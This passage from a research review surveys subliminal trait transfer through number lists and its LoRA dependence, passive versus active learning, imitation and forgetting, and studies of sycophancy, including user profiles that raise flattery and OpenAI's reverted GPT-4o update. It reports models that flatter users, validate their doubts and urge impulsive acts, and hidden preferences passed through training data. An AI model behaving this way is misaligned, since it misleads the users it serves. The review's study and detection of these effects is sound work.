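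This also explains the need for a shared base model. A shift towards cats changes the numbers a model writes in a way specific to that model. Applying Qwen's shift to Qwen made it better at predicting the numbers from a Qwen teacher, so training on those numbers favours that shift. Applying the corresponding shift to OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The need for a shared base model may apply mainly to numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have passed traits between different kinds of models through ordinary language.

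### Does subliminal learning depend on LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. They varied the rank, or width, of the LoRA adapter, which limits how complicated a change it can make. A Qwen model with seven billion weights, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, mentioned wolves in these shares of its answers:

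| Adapter rank | Answers that mention wolves (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 50.4 |
| 64 | 46.3 |
| 128 | 37.1 |
| 256 | 22.0 |
| 512 | 10.3 |

The effect peaked at medium ranks (rank 8 for cats) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. This may be because a general shift towards wolves is a simple change that partly accounts for the teacher's numbers, while a less restricted update can fit the numbers directly without changing the model's other preferences.

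Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the context. They had trained the wolf model with a system message that introduced it as Qwen. When they tested it without that message, mentions of wolves never rose above about 13% at any rank. In tests with cats and eagles, switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Although the preference was stored in the weights, it took a familiar word in the context to bring it out.

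Replications in the autumn of 2026 confirmed the effect, though most could not settle the question about LoRA. Van der Weijden and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Ministral, and used LoRA only at rank 8. Zhao and Zhong also used rank 8. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the effect to seven new kinds of training data. This shows that the effect doesn't require number lists, but leaves open what happens without LoRA.

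Vo and colleagues used rank 16 and tested whether a preference survives when each student becomes the next teacher. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Its student did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Every generation started from the original weights, so the preference could pass between generations only through the number lists. The rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers selected because their teachers produced plenty of usable lists.

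Without the system message, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal states were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers. Adding one such model's shift, measured with the system message in place, to the original model made it mention owls even without the message. A behavioural test run in the wrong context can therefore miss a preference that training has left in the weights.

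Amjith and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the LoRA explanation. They trained a newer Qwen model, which also processes images, on 100,000 number lists per teacher, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used. The log-probability of the teacher's favourite rose by an average of 3.87 at rank 8 and still by 3.42 at rank 256, making the favourite roughly 48 and 31 times as probable. The log-probability rose in all 12 students at every rank they tried.

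They also fully fine-tuned students on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, then used these models to interpret the prompts for an image generator. The generator still drew cats more often than it did with the original model. This contradicts the claim that the effect always disappears without LoRA, but the experiment tested only one preference and measured the effect differently from Nief and colleagues, who counted words in sampled answers. A preference can become many times more probable without appearing in those answers. The rank of the adapter and the wording of the context affect how strong subliminal learning is, but calling it an artefact of LoRA overstates the evidence.

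Even a side effect limited to LoRA would matter for personal assistants, since most of the experiments that stored a user's history in weights used LoRA adapters. Amjith and colleagues check an adapter for hidden preferences, without looking at the training data, by comparing its changes to the weights with directions in the model that stand for particular words. For 25 of 30 students, the method ranked the teacher's favourite first among 30 possible answers. With teachers that hated something, the highest-ranked words were often negative ones such as "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing was much harder to find.

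## Learning by acting and learning from a record of the actions

In subliminal learning, the same number lists could change one student and barely affect another, depending on their starting weights. A record of actions can also be enough for one learner but not another. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two agents on the same video game experience. The agent that chose the actions learned to play, while the one that learned only from the record usually played badly.

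The design comes from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

### Two players and one record

The agents used reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, in this case game points. Each agent was a neural network that estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In simplified form, training moved each estimate towards

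r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The active agent played each of 57 Atari games for 200 million steps. The passive agent played only when the researchers tested it. It had the same design as the active agent and trained on the same batches of recorded steps in the same order. The only other difference was its random starting weights.

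After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. Their estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and differed more for the others, which were rare in the record. When the active agent overestimates a rare action, it tries the action, scores badly and lowers its estimate, but the passive agent may never see the result because it learns only from the record.

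Choosing the actions adds nothing to the training step itself. If the passive agent had started with the same weights as the active one, it would have made the same updates and become a copy of it, apart from rounding. The passive agent does worse because the record contains corrections for the active agent's mistakes, and the passive agent makes different mistakes.

### What closes the gap

These agents train partly on their own estimates, so one overestimate can spread to others. To test whether this caused the passive agent's failure, Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active agent's training targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Extra training on the same data made its performance worse.

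Changing the record helped more. The gap between the two agents narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, so the passive agent saw the results of more choices. Randomness in the game itself made no real difference, because it added no new choices to the record. Storing more of the past games mostly delayed the failure.

In another version, the researchers copied an agent that already played well. One copy stopped learning and kept playing, while the other trained on those games. The copies started with identical weights, so at first the learner trained on its own way of playing. The learner's play still collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the researchers replaced the usual training with direct prediction of the score that followed each action. Ostrovski and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the prediction error fell as intended while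 the learner's play collapsed.

Any advantage a learner gets from training on a record of its own games is temporary, because each update changes how it plays while the record still shows how it used to play. The definition of on-policy data therefore refers to the learner's current behaviour.

When 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own current experience, the gap shrank greatly, and at 50% it disappeared. Training the passive agent to copy the active agent's estimates for every action, including actions the active agent had not taken, also reduced the gap and closed it in some games. Context distillation has a similar advantage over ordinary fine-tuning because it trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, not only on the tokens in the text.

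Later experiments confirmed the effect, but their results differ on how much of its own experience an agent needs. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, let the passive agent play 10% of the episodes in 55 Atari games and trained both agents on all the episodes. The passive agent still did much worse. The problem also affected groups of ten agents that shared their data. In most games, a typical member of the group did worse than a single agent that had generated the same amount of data alone.

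Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and then practise using those predictions. On many of the 31 tasks, passive agents, which learned from a record, exploited errors in their predictions during practice and then failed in the real environment, even though a simulated robot obeys the same physics whoever controls it. In a maze, places on the active agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in the record, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two kinds of passive agent.

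The passive agents did worse when their records contained only skilled behaviour, and better when the records included deliberate exploration. Letting the agents collect some data of their own also restored their performance. If they collected it only after their predictions became unreliable, they needed about 6% as much data as the original record contained. On a few tasks, passive agents needed no help and learned faster, because they could study successful attempts from the start.

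The agents in these experiments began with random weights. A language model has already been trained on text about many situations, so its guesses about actions missing from a record should be better than theirs.

### How an imitator's mistakes add up

A language model fine-tuned on transcripts imitates whoever wrote them and doesn't estimate rewards. Its own mistakes can lead it into situations that the transcripts don't contain. In a racing game, for example, an expert who never leaves the road provides no examples of how to drive back onto it.

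Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses wrongly with probability e in the situations the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²e

The square arises because there are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. If e instead measures the error rate in the situations the imitator itself reaches, the bound becomes

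expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the expert + uTe

u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the expert cannot undo some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues train the imitator on the situations its own actions lead to. They let it act, ask the expert what it would have done at each point, add the answers to the data and train again. This requires an expert who can answer new questions, so a transcript alone is not enough.

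With T = 100 and e = 0.01, T²e is 100 and Te is 1. These values illustrate how the bounds scale and aren't predictions of the actual loss. Each of the 100 steps adds at most 1 to the total loss, so the total can't exceed 100 even without the T²e bound.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe a simple case in which the imitator is completely lost after its first mistake and pays the full cost of every remaining step. Its expected loss is

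eT + e(1 − e)(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)ᵀ⁻¹

The table compares this with an imitator that recovers immediately, so each mistake affects only one step. The error rate is 1% in both cases.

| Steps | Loss if it recovers immediately | Loss if it never recovers | Smaller of T²e and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 1,000 |

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that can question the expert while acting does no better than one that has only a record of the expert's actions. Some important situations may be so rare that neither learner meets them during training.

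Imitation from a record can also work better than the first bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the loss can grow in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and if the imitator can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and applies one set of rules at every step. They assume training with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for fine-tuning language models.

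Their analysis considers whole episodes. With enough recorded episodes, the imitator rarely departs from the expert at all, however long the episodes are. If it departs in 1% of episodes, its expected extra loss is at most 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000. But if the expert chooses partly at random, as language models usually do, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable.

### Why a model's own answers may protect its old skills

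Training on a model's own answers may also reduce forgetting, as it did in some of the experiments that distilled facts into weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitated answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and training made the correct ones more likely. The paper compared the best results of each method across dozens of settings. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities, and the difference was largest for mathematics.

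In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model writes the answers it trains on, and it usually also learns to avoid wrong ones. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers to the science questions. It forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. A method that added wrong answers from an outside model to the SFT data gave results similar to SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from using the model's own answers.

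A model that trains on its own correct answers changes relatively little. Suppose it gives one correct answer with probability 30%, another with 10%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives a target of 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of this target from the original probabilities is

0.75 log(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92

which is the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If an outside expert always gives the less likely of the two answers, the divergence is log(1/0.10), or about 2.3.

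Divergence on the new task also predicted how much the models forgot, explaining about 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image network. The image network's task allowed several correct labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to its original behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. The learner didn't need to produce the answers, as long as they were close to what it would have produced.

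Tests in 2026 partly support this account. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both imitated a larger Qwen model. Gemma lost a much broader range of abilities than Qwen did, presumably because the demonstrations were less like its own answers. On one difficult science test outside the training tasks, the imitating Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than SFT did, but taught the new task more slowly. It also suggests that divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting.

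The strongest challenge came in November 2026, when Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that SFT often looks bad because researchers choose its settings only for the score on the new task. In one comparison on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of the model's earlier ability.

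They then chose the settings for both goals and compared SFT with on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the right answer. The figures are percentage points:

| New task | Gain with SFT | Old ability lost | Gain with self-distillation | Old ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

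SFT matched self-distillation on two tasks but did clearly worse on the bar exam. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore makes it easier to learn without much forgetting, but isn't necessary. Poor tuning may not explain the whole gap that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because they had also compared many settings, and the gap was largest on mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues didn't train on.

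Joshi and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot a lot and runs that forgot little. This counts against the idea that smaller weight updates are enough to protect old knowledge.

### Learning to act from other agents' records

A record can teach a method as well as particular actions. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented to find out what caused what, then used the results to reach a goal. After this passive training, the agents could discover and use causal links that had never appeared in their training data, but only by running their own experiments.

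In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data* (2026), Yu, Kaushik and Thompson studied records that contain mistakes and corrections. They trained small transformers on written records of routes through a grid in which some cells carried a penalty. In one set, an expert always took the best route. In the other, a novice headed for the goal, ignoring the penalty cells, and an expert took over if the novice spent two consecutive steps in them.

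The models then had to find routes from costly cells, where no training route had begun. Models trained only on the expert's traces failed to produce valid routes. Those trained on the corrected novice's traces often reached the goal, sometimes by the best route. None of the models had helped produce either set of traces, so the advantage came from what the traces contained. The corrected novice's traces included recoveries from mistakes, which are missing when an expert never makes one.

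Models trained on the corrected traces also learned to enter the penalized cells. Labelling each step as the novice's or the expert's helped. When only 0.5% of the traces came from an expert acting alone, models trained without labels almost never found the best route around those cells. Models trained with labels found it about 30% of the time when prompted with the expert label. Without that label in the prompt, they failed completely unless some of their training traces had also been unlabelled. The label changed how the model used the same material, as it did with answers attributed to the model itself.

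### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks agents should learn continually from their own experience instead of from human data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and objects to treating it as a special phase. He and Javed, his former student, argue that because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

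The game experiments support part of this argument. An agent needs feedback on the mistakes it makes now, and even a skilled agent can get worse when it keeps training on a fixed record. But the experiments don't show that most of an agent's data must be its own. A modest share was often enough, and the grid experiment shows that other agents' mistakes can be useful too. The results on forgetting are also evidence against rejecting all synthetic data. Some model had to gain the experience through reinforcement learning first, but imitating that model worked about as well as reinforcement learning did.

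Explanations can also be more useful than an agent's own attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that a worked explanation helped more than a bare answer in all seven models they tested, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, even though each model had first tried the problem itself. However, the models' weights were fixed, so they weren't doing the continual learning that Sutton has in mind.

An agent that learned in that way for years would have to keep what it learned earlier. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm for continual learning. None of the training methods that O'Neill and colleagues tested on successive facts came close to eliminating forgetting.

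## Two weeks of real conversations, replayed or turned into a profile

In the game experiments, one agent learned from a record of another agent's play. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave four language models a record of another model's conversations, although the four models only read the record and their weights stayed fixed. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then gave each student's history to GPT 4.1 Mini and the four other models, either as a transcript or as a short user profile, and tested whether the history made the models more sycophantic.

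### Ten people who were in the wrong

Each student had one continuous conversation, and the chatbot received all of it with every new message. On average, a student sent 90 messages across ten different days, and the conversation came to about 34,400 tokens. The students asked about essays, budgets, code and, in one case, the health of dairy calves.

Jain and colleagues measured two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, the model is so agreeable or flattering that it protects the user's good opinion of themselves. In perspective sycophancy, the model mirrors the user's viewpoint too closely, for example by explaining a policy from the user's political standpoint.

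To measure the first kind, they took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The forum had decided against the person asking in all ten. One traveller, for instance, went to a hotel during a 17-hour delay and left behind a friend who had no visa to leave the airport. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

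The models answered under four conditions:

- with no context
- after a synthetic context, made of unrelated ChatGPT conversations joined together to match the length of a student's conversation
- after a student's real conversation
- with a profile of up to 20 sentences about the student's personality, drawn from that conversation

The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context and the change in percentage points under the other conditions. Changes in brackets were not statistically significant.

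| Model | No context (%) | Synthetic conversation | Real conversation | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

With a profile, Gemini found no fault with the user in about three-quarters of its answers. In three of the five models, the profile had a far larger effect than the conversation it came from. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. However, in a second analysis that combined all the conditions, the profile raised GPT 5.1's rate by a statistically significant 5.8 points.

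The rates are less certain than the changes. The forum judged the original posts, but ChatGPT shortened them for the experiment and turned romantic partners into friends. In one rewritten post, somebody with a full-time job wants fewer guests at home in the evening, and "You're not wrong" seems a fair answer. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes a stricter measure for comparing full histories with stored notes, which is how often the history makes a model switch to a biased answer on questions it answers correctly without context.

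### Why a profile might flatter more than a transcript

All of the profile's information came from the transcript, so extra information can't explain its larger effect. But the profile was much shorter than the transcript, covered only personality, and appeared close to the question. It also came with an instruction to answer "based on the personality traits", which the transcript did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user.

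Another of their results fits this. They asked Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini to describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. The models were no more sycophantic towards the students they had described accurately. A profile might still encourage flattery by being complimentary. One description called a student "diplomatic and considerate in personal interactions", which would make it easier for a model to side with that student in a quarrel. Giving the models another student's profile, or the instruction without a profile, would have helped separate these explanations.

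The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the students, yet they raised sycophancy in Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini about as much as the real ones did. So most of the transcript's effect on these two models probably had little to do with the user.

Unrelated conversations made GPT 5.1 less sycophantic, but real ones did not. Its sycophancy rate was about 14 points higher after a real conversation than after an unrelated one of the same length. This was the largest such difference among the five models, although the researchers did not test whether it was significant. GPT 5.1 may therefore be more sensitive to personal material than its small changes from the no-context condition suggest.

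Llama 4 Scout's results are the hardest to interpret. After some long contexts it produced nonsense, such as answering a request for advice with "You are Llama 4". The researchers excluded the contexts that caused this, 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the synthetic ones, but a milder form of the problem could have affected the remaining answers. The researchers suggest that Llama's profiles had little effect because it was bad at writing them.

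### Four models reading a fifth model's replies

GPT 4.1 Mini wrote every reply in the real conversations, so giving it a transcript was almost the same as having the student ask for advice in the live chat at the end of the two weeks. By the identity argument, the two would be identical if the researchers had not removed messages that mentioned GPT or ChatGPT. The model's rise of 4.5 points is therefore the best estimate of how the accumulated conversation would have changed the advice these students received.

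The other four models read replies they had not written, presumably in turns labelled as their own. If a model continues in the manner of its earlier turns, these transcripts could have made it judge more like GPT 4.1 Mini, which found no fault with the user in 73% of cases even without context. Gemini and Llama did shift that way, but Claude hardly changed. The synthetic conversations can't show whether this explains the shifts, because ChatGPT had written the replies in those too. Replacing the replies with each model's own would test the explanation, but the students' follow-up messages might then no longer fit, as in the similar test by Huang and colleagues.

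### Political explanations

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students compared an answer written with their transcript in context to one written without it, using a four-point scale to rate how closely each matched their political views. The researchers did not test profiles here, so this part of the study can't show whether a profile and a transcript differ in effect.

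The transcript alone made no significant difference to the ratings, but it did matter when it revealed the student's politics. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess at their views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. Students whose views the model described very accurately rated the answers closer to their own views than students whose views it couldn't infer, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 points for GPT 4.1 Mini.

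Part of this could be because generous students might rate both the guess and the answers highly. But the change between each student's two ratings also tended to be more positive when the guess was accurate, which generosity alone would not explain.

In 48% of pairs, the students gave the two answers different ratings. This is weak evidence that the transcript changed the answers, because a model can propose a different policy each time it is asked. In one pair about election integrity, one answer proposed photo identification for voters and the other paper ballots. The researchers would have needed ratings of pairs in which both answers were written without context to know how much variation to expect.

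### Content, length and position

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta varied the content of the context more systematically in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written for 953 invented people. They measured inappropriate agreement, or failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. If a user asks how vaccines cause autism, for example, an answer that calls the matter "still debated" would count, even if it never says that they do.

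The researchers tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile in the system message. The profile described either the person asking or someone very different. In some conditions, they also put about 32,000 tokens of conversation between the profile and the question. The conversation was the asker's own, another person's, a series of maths and science problems, or a mixture. The figures are changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points:

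| Conversation before the question | Effect of the conversation alone | Further effect of the asker's profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +7.0 |
| Maths and science | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The asker's own | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Another person's | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| Half the asker's own, half maths and science | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| A tenth the asker's own, the rest maths and science | +2.4 | +2.0 |

Placing the asker's profile directly before the question produced the largest rise, 6.97 points before rounding. Another person's profile in the same place had almost no effect (0.35 points, within the margin of error), so the rise came from the profile's content. The student experiment lacked this control. The researchers wrote each question to suit the person in the matching profile, so that profile was nearly always relevant. They expect a smaller effect with real users, whose histories contain fewer and less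 obvious clues.

Length alone did not increase agreement, since the maths and science problems slightly reduced it. Unrelated conversations had a different effect on three of the models that Jain and colleagues tested, perhaps because those conversations were about facts and writing instead of calculations.

The content of a long conversation mattered too. Compared with maths and science problems of the same length, the user's own conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 3.2 points, and another person's raised it by 3.7. A mixture with only a tenth personal conversation had at least as much effect as a fully personal one. The models may have been responding more to a personal style of conversation than to facts about the user.

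The effect of position is less clear. The profile added 7.0 points when it came directly before the question but only 3.9 when the maths and science problems came between them. Those problems increased both the distance from the profile to the question and the total length of the context. None of the 13 conditions separated the two by putting the problems first and the profile directly before the question.

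The profile added even less after a personal conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the conversation had already supplied much of the same information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the profile also lost much of its effect after another person's conversation, which did not describe the person asking.

With no conversation in between, the asker's profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The models included Llama 4 Maverick, a close relative of Llama 4 Scout. Every model received the same ready-made profiles, so this somewhat supports the idea that Llama 4 Scout had failed to write useful profiles itself.

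How users express themselves can matter more than the profile. Without added context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

### Personal details in the wrong place

Flattery is only one way for an assistant to misuse what it knows about a user. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested for three kinds of over-personalisation:

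- irrelevance, when an answer brings in personal details that the question doesn't call for
- repetition, when answers to different questions keep returning to the same details
- sycophancy, when the model puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy

The test has 1,700 questions about 20 people, based on long recorded dialogues. The researchers ran six models without memory and with four memory systems, making 30 combinations. Memory lowered the overall score in every case, by between 26.2% and 61.1% of the score without it. GPT-4o-mini scored as follows, with higher numbers meaning less over-personalisation in all but the last column:

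| Memory | Overall | Unrelated questions | False facts | False memories | Recall on a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | 81.0 | 68.5 | not tested |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 | 77.6 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 37.8 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 77.9 |

A model without memory automatically gets a nearly perfect score on unrelated questions. If somebody who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, a model that knows nothing about the cooking can't mention it. The results on false facts are more worrying, because every memory system cut scores roughly in half, even though the model could have corrected these mistakes without knowing anything about the user.

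Hu and colleagues note that systems that summarise or organise memories did worse overall than plain retrieval. For GPT-4o-mini, most of that difference came from unrelated questions. On false facts, these systems did about as well as retrieval. The test therefore doesn't show that summaries generally make models more sycophantic than retrieved text does. It also has no condition where the model sees the full transcript.

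Systems that remembered more did not always over-personalise more. MemOS had by far the best recall and one of the lowest overall scores, but Mem0 had very low recall and still scored below plain retrieval.

The memory systems often fetched notes even when none was relevant. The models then gave each token of those notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. This fits the idea that the notes distract the models, but it doesn't prove that they caused the errors.

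Making the model check whether its notes were relevant, or condensing them first, helped only partly. The most effective methods improved the overall score by up to 20%, but often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall improved the score by at most 6.7%. All the questions were synthetic and standalone, so the test can't show whether users would object to these answers or learn to ask differently.

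### When the user adapts as well

All of these experiments fix what the user says before the model answers. In a live conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's replies. For a history h made up of user messages uₜ and replies rₜ, the probability is

P(h) = Π P(uₜ | earlier turns) · P(rₜ | earlier turns, uₜ; θ)

The product runs over all the turns. Replacing GPT 4.1 Mini with Gemini changes θ and therefore the replies, which in turn change what the user is likely to write next. A student whom the chatbot keeps reassuring might ask for more personal advice, or describe later conflicts more one-sidedly. A replay shows how Gemini responds to a history that GPT 4.1 Mini helped create, but not what conversation the student and Gemini would have had.

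In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) provide some evidence about how users change. They studied about 140,000 chats by 7,955 users of a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, so "Please write a poem" and "Please fix this code" count as different tasks with the same phrasing.

People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new phrasings. For regular users, the average number of each after i chats was close to

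tasks ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

phrasings ≈ 1.004 log(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 chats, these formulas give about 14 kinds of task and between three and four kinds of phrasing. Most of the change came in the first three to five chats. Different users settled on different phrasings, so they weren't all finding one best way to talk to a model.

Early habits tended to last. Users who wrote "please" in their first five chats used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some people are more polite than others, so the researchers tried to account for this by giving each user their own baseline in the analysis. Early use still predicted later use, but the researchers stress that chat logs can't show that early use caused later use.

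The best sign that users respond to the model itself comes from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing had settled before the move, but their first chats with GPT-4 differed noticeably from their last ones with GPT-3.5. However, these people chose when to switch, and the study had no comparison group of similar users who stayed with GPT-3.5, so the change could also reflect new interests or the passage of time.

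Jain and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots often for the student experiment, so, given these findings, many probably arrived with settled ways of asking. Their opening messages might have been much the same with another model, which would make a replay more realistic. But Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each chat, not at how people respond to an answer, which is where flattery would most directly affect what a user says next. Their logs also contain no ratings, so we can't tell whether people kept a phrasing because it worked well or because they never tried another.

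Jain and colleagues suggest field studies in which people judge answers to test questions in their own chats. To compare a transcript with a profile, researchers would also need to randomly assign people to one or the other from the start. The groups' histories could then develop differently, and that difference would be part of the result.

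## Models trained on their users

The students' conversations changed the models' input but not their weights. A developer can also train a model on how people react to it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system message to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

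The new system message could only work against the tendency, which was still in the weights. Restoring the old version removed the tendency, along with anything the update had improved. OpenAI could do this only because it had kept the old weights.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In simplified form, an answer y receives the reward

R(y) = a₁r₁(y) + a₂r₂(y) + …

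where each r is the score from one signal, such as correctness or safety, and each a sets how much that signal counts. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score when the weight on the users' signal, a₂, is more than half the weight on the main signal, a₁, because its advantage with users (0.4a₂) is then larger than its disadvantage on the main signal (0.2a₁).

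OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the buttons. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

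On memory, OpenAI reported that it had seen cases where stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. (In the later student experiment, user profiles clearly increased flattery in three of five models.)

None of the checks OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The results of its standard behaviour tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training on ratings makes a model more flattering, a test based on ratings will tend to favour the more flattering model.

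Everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT received the same new weights, including people who had never pressed either feedback button. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each user has a separate adapter, one person's material affects only that person's model. The GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a developer trains one model on many people's approval, but it isn't direct evidence about personal models.

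### Training on simulated approval

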